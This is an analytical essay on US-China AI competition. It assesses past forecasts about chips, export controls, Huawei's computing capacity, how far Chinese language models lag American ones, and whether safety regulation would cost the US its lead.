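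Both training on huge data sets and generating synthetic data take a lot of computing power. As developers do more of either, chips become the limit on what they can build. Allen therefore expected national competition in AI, outside military uses, to centre on the semiconductor industry. His forecast was a better guide to the next few years than Lee's emphasis on data, or Allison and Schmidt's later view that talent mattered more than computing power.

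He was less successful at working out who would benefit. Allen thought China's prospects were better in AI chips than in semiconductors generally, because a chip designed for AI could beat a general-purpose graphics chip even if an older factory made it. His example was Google's first AI chip, which Google said was 15 to 30 times faster than graphics chips of its day. It used 28 nm technology, which was already widely available in China. But the graphics chip in Google's comparison also used 28 nm technology, so the test showed that a specialised design helped, but not that it could make up for an older factory. Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics chips, soon built specialised AI circuits into its products and made them in better factories.

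Still, Allen's optimism looked reasonable at first. Huawei launched a 7 nm AI chip in mid-2019, and Nvidia did not sell one until 2020, according to Allen's Senate testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). Then the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC.

### The five-year forecast

Allen predicted that Chinese policies would probably be enough for China to win "a defensible competitive advantage across many AI application markets" within five years, by February 2024. He also expected China to "at least" narrow the gap with foreign firms in many segments of the chip market. His forecast assumed no "major change in U.S. policy to increase competitiveness" and no "major Chinese economic crisis".

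Export controls don't clearly meet the first condition, because they are meant to slow China down, not to make American firms more competitive. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, fits the wording better, but few of those factories were producing anything by early 2024. China had a severe property slump, but its economy kept growing. It therefore seems fair to hold Allen to the forecast.

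Allen's claim about applications is too vague to score properly, because he didn't say which markets he meant, how many counted as "many", or what makes an advantage defensible. China kept its lead in consumer drones, but it already had that lead in 2019. The biggest new market of the period was for general-purpose chatbots, and American companies opened it.

The part about chips was more accurate. It was about right on "many" segments, though these did not include the most advanced AI chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, started making 7 nm chips in July 2021, about three years after TSMC's first 7 nm phone processors went on sale, down from a five-year delay at 14 nm. Allen told the Senate that SMIC then stayed at 7 nm for years because it could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. He also cited a 2024 analysis by the research firm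 Bernstein, which expected China to beat its official 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials.

### How the export controls worked

The Biden administration announced its main export controls on 7 October 2022. Allen had moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, after three years at the Pentagon. In *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, published by CSIS, he called the rules "a genuine landmark". He later became one of the best-informed critics of how the government carried them out.

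His main account is CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from March 2025. The 2022 rules blocked chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of the limits. But Nvidia could disable parts of a finished chip by blowing tiny fuses on it. It slowed the connections on its A100, kept the processing power the same, and legally sold the result to China as the A800. It then sold a similarly modified version of its next chip as the H800. Officials realised by December 2022 that the rules were not working as intended, but did not close the gap until October 2023.

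By early 2024 smugglers were also bringing banned chips into China on a large scale. Huawei used shell companies to obtain over two million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC. The controls were loose for much of the period up to early 2025, so Chinese progress in that time is poor evidence that tight controls fail.

Angela Zhang, a law professor, argued that the restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient. Allen replied that every AI company was already trying to do that, and that with more chips China might well have been ahead. He added that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so most of those it didn't sell to China went to American buyers. His reply about efficiency is strong, but nobody can check what would have happened without the controls. The best testimony for Allen's side comes from Liang Wenfeng, the head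 of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

Much of the paper, like the 2019 report, relies on unnamed sources. Allen's sources said that 20% of SMIC's AI chips worked fully, while the *Financial Times*, citing two anonymous people, reported 40%. Outsiders have no good way to tell which figure is right, and the higher one would mean China was producing twice as many usable chips.

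Allen concluded that American firms were still ahead but that it was "unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two", however strict the controls. He judged DeepSeek's models of January 2025 broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, a lag of roughly half a year. In 2019 he had expected China's position to strengthen unless American policy changed, but by 2025 he thought that even a drastic change could only preserve a short lead.

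### The gap in computing power

Allen also predicted in March 2025 that China would have millions of Huawei's AI chips within a year or two. Estimates from the research group Epoch AI suggest he was about right on the number. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei had sold around 1.5 million units of its two main AI chips by the end of March 2026. Epoch expected it to make another 1.5 million chips over 2026 as a whole.

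The chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, however. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei would make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's chips would therefore provide roughly 1/25 as much total computing power. This gap is much wider than in Ding's hardware figures for 2015 and 2017, but it is between two companies rather than two countries. China also has Nvidia chips and other domestic suppliers, and Nvidia sells to the whole world.

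Cottier and Bye studied one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with Epoch's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site had the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about 12% at the top of the range. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

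The rapid rate of progress explains much of how a fourteenfold gap in computing power could produce a lag in models of only about a year or less. Allen cited Epoch estimates that the computing resources used for AI were growing 4.6-fold a year, while better algorithms were making each unit of computing three times as useful each year. Together, these gains amount to nearly fourteenfold progress a year, so a developer with a fourteenth of the computing power and equally good algorithms would be about one year behind. This calculation is rough because it treats one data centre as all the computing power a developer can use, but the result falls within Allen's "year or two".

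The same arithmetic casts some doubt on his expectation that the controls would hurt China more over time. The lag grows only if the ratio of American to Chinese computing power grows. Somala and Bye expected Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total output until 2030. If output grows at a steady rate, a constant four-year delay keeps that ratio constant, so the handicap for Chinese developers would be large but not growing.

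## Examining Chinese language models: the 2023 Foreign Affairs essay and regulation

By 2023, there were enough published Chinese models for analysts to examine them directly. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) studied 26 large models that Chinese laboratories released between 2020 and 2022. They recorded each model's developer, chips, number of parameters and test results and, where they could, its training compute (the total amount of calculation used to train it). They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories, some of whom had worked on the models.

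In their study, published in April 2023, they judged the best Chinese models "not far behind" the best Western ones. They based this partly on size. OpenAI had announced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020, and less than a year later Huawei's PanGu-α had 207 billion. They also relied on test scores. In July 2021 Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a collection of English language tests, and the developers of two Chinese image generators reported better results than OpenAI's DALL-E.

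### Why parameter counts mislead

A bigger model isn't better if its developers train it on too little text. For an ordinary language model, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ calculations. Researchers often convert such figures to petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the number of calculations a one-petaflop machine does in a day, and training GPT-3 took about 3,650 of them.

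| Model | Parameters | Training compute (petaFLOP/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 3,650 |
| PanGu-α (Huawei, 2021) | 207 billion | 796 |
| Yuan 1.0 (Inspur, 2021) | 245 billion | 4,095 |
| M6-10T (Alibaba, 2021) | 10 trillion | about 64 |

Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens, less than a seventh of the number used to train GPT-3. Ding and Xiao give its training compute as 796 petaflop/s-days in their text, but the figure in their table works out to about 675, and the usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives 575. All three figures are less than a quarter of GPT-3's training compute.

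M6-10T is a more extreme case, with 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but about 1/57 of the training compute. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small fraction of its parameters on any given piece of text, so its developers could add parameters with very little extra compute.

The most famous parameter count was the 1.75 trillion claimed for WuDao 2.0, which the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced in the summer of 2021. That was ten times as many as GPT-3 had, and *Forbes* greeted WuDao 2.0 as "bigger, stronger, faster AI". But WuDao 2.0 was a family of separate systems, including a language model, an image generator and a model that matched pictures with text. The language model had 11 billion parameters, or 198 billion in a mixture-of-experts version. Two years later, no paper had clearly described a model with 1.75 trillion.

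Yuan 1.0 is better evidence of Chinese ability because it exceeded GPT-3 in both size and training compute. It did so in October 2021, seventeen months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan may have roughly matched GPT-3 two months later, but the study's text and table give figures for its training compute that differ by a factor of about seven.

### The essay in Foreign Affairs

In June 2023 Ding and Xiao joined Helen Toner to write "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" for *Foreign Affairs*. They now said China trailed in large language models by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them the country's models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones.

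The essay's other evidence helps to explain why China might be behind, but doesn't show by how much. Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its rival to ChatGPT, in March 2023 with recorded examples instead of a live demonstration, and early users found it had trouble with simple arithmetic and translation. Seventeen of the Chinese models the authors examined used Nvidia chips, and only three used Chinese ones. Relying on Nvidia was a serious weakness only if the supply stopped, and Nvidia kept selling slightly modified chips to China until October 2023.

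Censorship also handicapped Chinese developers by making their chatbots less useful. Developers don't understand a chatbot's inner workings well enough to block one topic precisely, so they have to block too much. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

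The two-to-three-year estimate is the essay's only direct evidence that China was "years" behind. If it describes a lag, it would put the best Chinese models of June 2023 at the American level of mid-2020 to mid-2021, roughly that of GPT-3. That is believable, but readers can't check it because the authors don't say how many researchers gave the estimate, who they were, or which American model they had in mind.

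### Two verdicts in two months

Ding and Xiao don't explain why the assessment changed from "not far behind" in April to "years, not months" in June, so any explanation is an inference. The obvious one is OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The April study covered models only up to the end of 2022, and they were still trying out the Chinese systems in January. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, roughly sixty times as many as Yuan 1.0.

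GPT-4 can explain only part of the change, though. It greatly widened the gap in capability, but it didn't lengthen the lag in time. If Chinese models were at GPT-3's level in early 2023, they were nearly three years behind both before and after GPT-4's release.

The choice of evidence probably matters more. The April verdict was based on parameter counts and on test results that developers had mostly reported themselves, while the June essay relied on researchers' opinions and users' experience. These kinds of evidence can differ widely. Baidu, for example, set a record on SuperGLUE in 2021 but launched a disappointing chatbot in 2023. The April study also included reasons to doubt its verdict, such as PanGu-α's short training and the confusion over WuDao 2.0. On this reading, the June essay was the better assessment of the same models, although there was little evidence for the number it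 gave.

### How large the lag turned out to be

Epoch combines many tests into a single index of model capability. For each day since 2023 it takes the score of the best Chinese model and works out how long ago the best American model was at that level. DeepSeek assessed its own V4 Pro model in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the same model independently. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used another combined index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use but not download. His results appear in Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

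| Chinese models | Compared with | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best on each day, 2023 to 2025 | Best American models, combined index | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's own assessment | Frontier models, standard reasoning tests | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, US government assessment | Best American models, tests in five fields | about 8 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Best closed models open to the public, combined index | 93 days |

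None of these figures shows that the essay was wrong about June 2023. Epoch AI's data begin in January 2023, so they can't show a two-year lag in June of that year. They do show that the estimate went out of date quickly. A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4's release and less than a year after the essay. The essay's more cautious claim, that China did not look ready to surge ahead, has held up much better. Every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

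The two assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro differ mainly because they used different tests. DeepSeek found that the model beat GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4. CAISI found it close to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. V4 did well on public tests, scoring 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It was much further behind GPT-5.5 on a programming test that CAISI had built and never published (44% to 78%) and on a hard set of hacking problems (32% to 71%).

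CAISI has an interest in the result. Its parent agency, NIST, says President Trump's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and that its work is meant to advance American leadership. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain why its figure differs from DeepSeek's. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, also found open models eight to ten months behind closed ones on private tests but only four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and its questions can leak into the training data. CAISI's figure for this model is therefore probably more accurate than DeepSeek's.

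An eight-month gap can also mean a large difference in performance. CAISI rates models on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4, so its odds were about twelve times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 would be expected to succeed about 7% of the time.

Raschka's three months come from a different comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. A lag measured on release day shows Chinese developers at their closest, while Epoch's average includes the months between releases. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This matters more for the American companies, which have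 stronger models that they haven't released.

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. The Council on Foreign Relations saw no sign of that in DeepSeek V4 and thought the gap might be widening. Epoch AI later put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026, but it grouped models by how they were released rather than by country. Since the spring of 2024, the Chinese lag has probably been between about two months and a little over a year, depending on the date and the tests.

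### The argument about regulation

The *Foreign Affairs* essay focused less on ranking the two countries than on answering an argument against regulating AI. Eric Schmidt had said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the Senate that regulation might slow American industry so much that China or someone else would move faster. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI prepared training data, said that month that America's position was "relatively precarious" and that it had to move fastest. Altman and Wang both ran companies that new rules might affect.

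Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that the US could regulate AI without handing the lead to China. They argued that China was years behind and that, because it depended on American research, it would slow down if America did. They said Chinese developers already faced harsher rules and a weaker economy, and that good regulation need not slow American companies. They also warned that the harms from AI would grow if it went unregulated.

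The claim that China was years behind has failed, but the conclusion about regulation may still hold, because it depends on how much regulation would slow the US relative to the length of its lead. If rules permanently made American progress 10% slower and did not affect China, the US would lose 1.2 months of its lead each year. At that rate, a two-year lead would last twenty years, and a seven-month lead would last nearly six years.

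Actual proposals would probably cost much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post that supports safety rules, examines recent California and New York bills that would make the largest companies publish safety policies and test for catastrophic risks. It estimates that the bills would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next set of demands might add another 1%. If the US can train models ten times as large as China's, an extra 2% would reduce the ratio to about 9.8. At the 4.6-fold yearly growth in computing that Allen cited, 2% equals about five days of growth. Even if the estimate for the current bills is ten times too low, a 10% cost equals about three weeks, which would be trivial if the US led by two years but noticeable if it led by three months.

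If the government made American developers wait 90 days before releasing each new model, almost all of the lag that Raschka measured would disappear. But the developers could keep using the model and training its successor in the meantime, so the United States would lose much less ground in research than in public products.

The claim that Chinese models depend on American advances is harder to judge. "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" compared China to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream. This was a good reason not to expect China to pull ahead while it was years behind. It is a weaker reason when the gap is a few months, because a cyclist in the slipstream is well placed to overtake if the leader slows down. Chinese models haven't led since 2023, which is consistent with dependence, but a shortage of chips would also explain it.

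### What China's own rules did

The essay, unlike Schmidt, was right that China regulated AI more heavily than the US. It also argued that these rules could prove "a real impediment" to Chinese developers. It cited the April 2023 draft rules, which required training data to be truthful, a standard that is close to impossible to meet with text collected from the web.

The final rules, which the government issued in July 2023, were softer on this point. Companies must take effective measures to improve the accuracy of their data, and research and development that doesn't lead to a service for the Chinese public is exempt. But the rules were still demanding, according to Sheehan (2026) in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. Developers must register their models and test them before release on thousands of sensitive questions, and the models must answer at least 90% "correctly".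 Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

Chinese developers then closed much of the gap anyway. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that regulation and competitiveness are compatible. He credits China's researchers and large technology companies, and says regulators wrote narrow rules and learned from frequent meetings with companies. This supports the essay's conclusion but undermines one of its arguments, because heavy rules hindered Chinese developers less than the authors expected. Chinese companies might still have caught up faster without the rules.

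### The same warning in 2024 and 2026

Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill, used the warning about China again in 2024. The bill would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September but gave a different reason, that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

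OpenAI's opposition also weakened a supporting point in the *Foreign Affairs* essay. The essay had contrasted social media companies, which resisted regulation, with AI companies, which were asking for it. By 2024 some of those AI companies were resisting a specific bill.

In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI testing hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the US was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. In June he signed a version that left participation voluntary and asked companies to give the government 30 days, instead of 90, to test powerful new models before release. Wang had opposed delay in 2023 for the opposite reason, that America's position was precarious. People can evidently cite competition with China as a reason to oppose delay whatever they think the gap is, so better measurements alone are unlikely to settle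 the argument.

### If a few months could decide everything

The best objection to the essay is that a short lead may be extremely valuable. If AI soon becomes powerful enough to give its owner a lasting advantage, a country that is three months ahead can't risk losing three weeks, and a series of small rules could together delay it by more than that. The essay contains no good answer to this, because it assumed a lead of years.

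Astral Codex Ten replies that anyone who believes this should worry much more about chips. It cites estimates that the US would add between 10 and 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026, depending on how much China smuggled, and that selling China advanced chips could cut the ratio to about two. Safety rules would have a tiny effect by comparison. This is a convincing argument for giving chips priority, but a government could both restrict chip sales and avoid new safety rules. The stronger reply is that safety rules can protect a lead. The California law that the post discusses requires companies to say how they secure their models against theft, and a stolen model could eliminate a lead of several months at once.

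The objection is stronger against rules for people and organisations that use AI. Under a 2024 Colorado law, organisations that use AI to make important decisions would have to assess it for discrimination every year and let people appeal those decisions. According to Astral Codex Ten, such rules could deter small companies from using AI at all. If Ding is right that a country benefits from technology mainly by using it widely, deterring them could harm the US more than a delay at OpenAI would, even if American models were years ahead.
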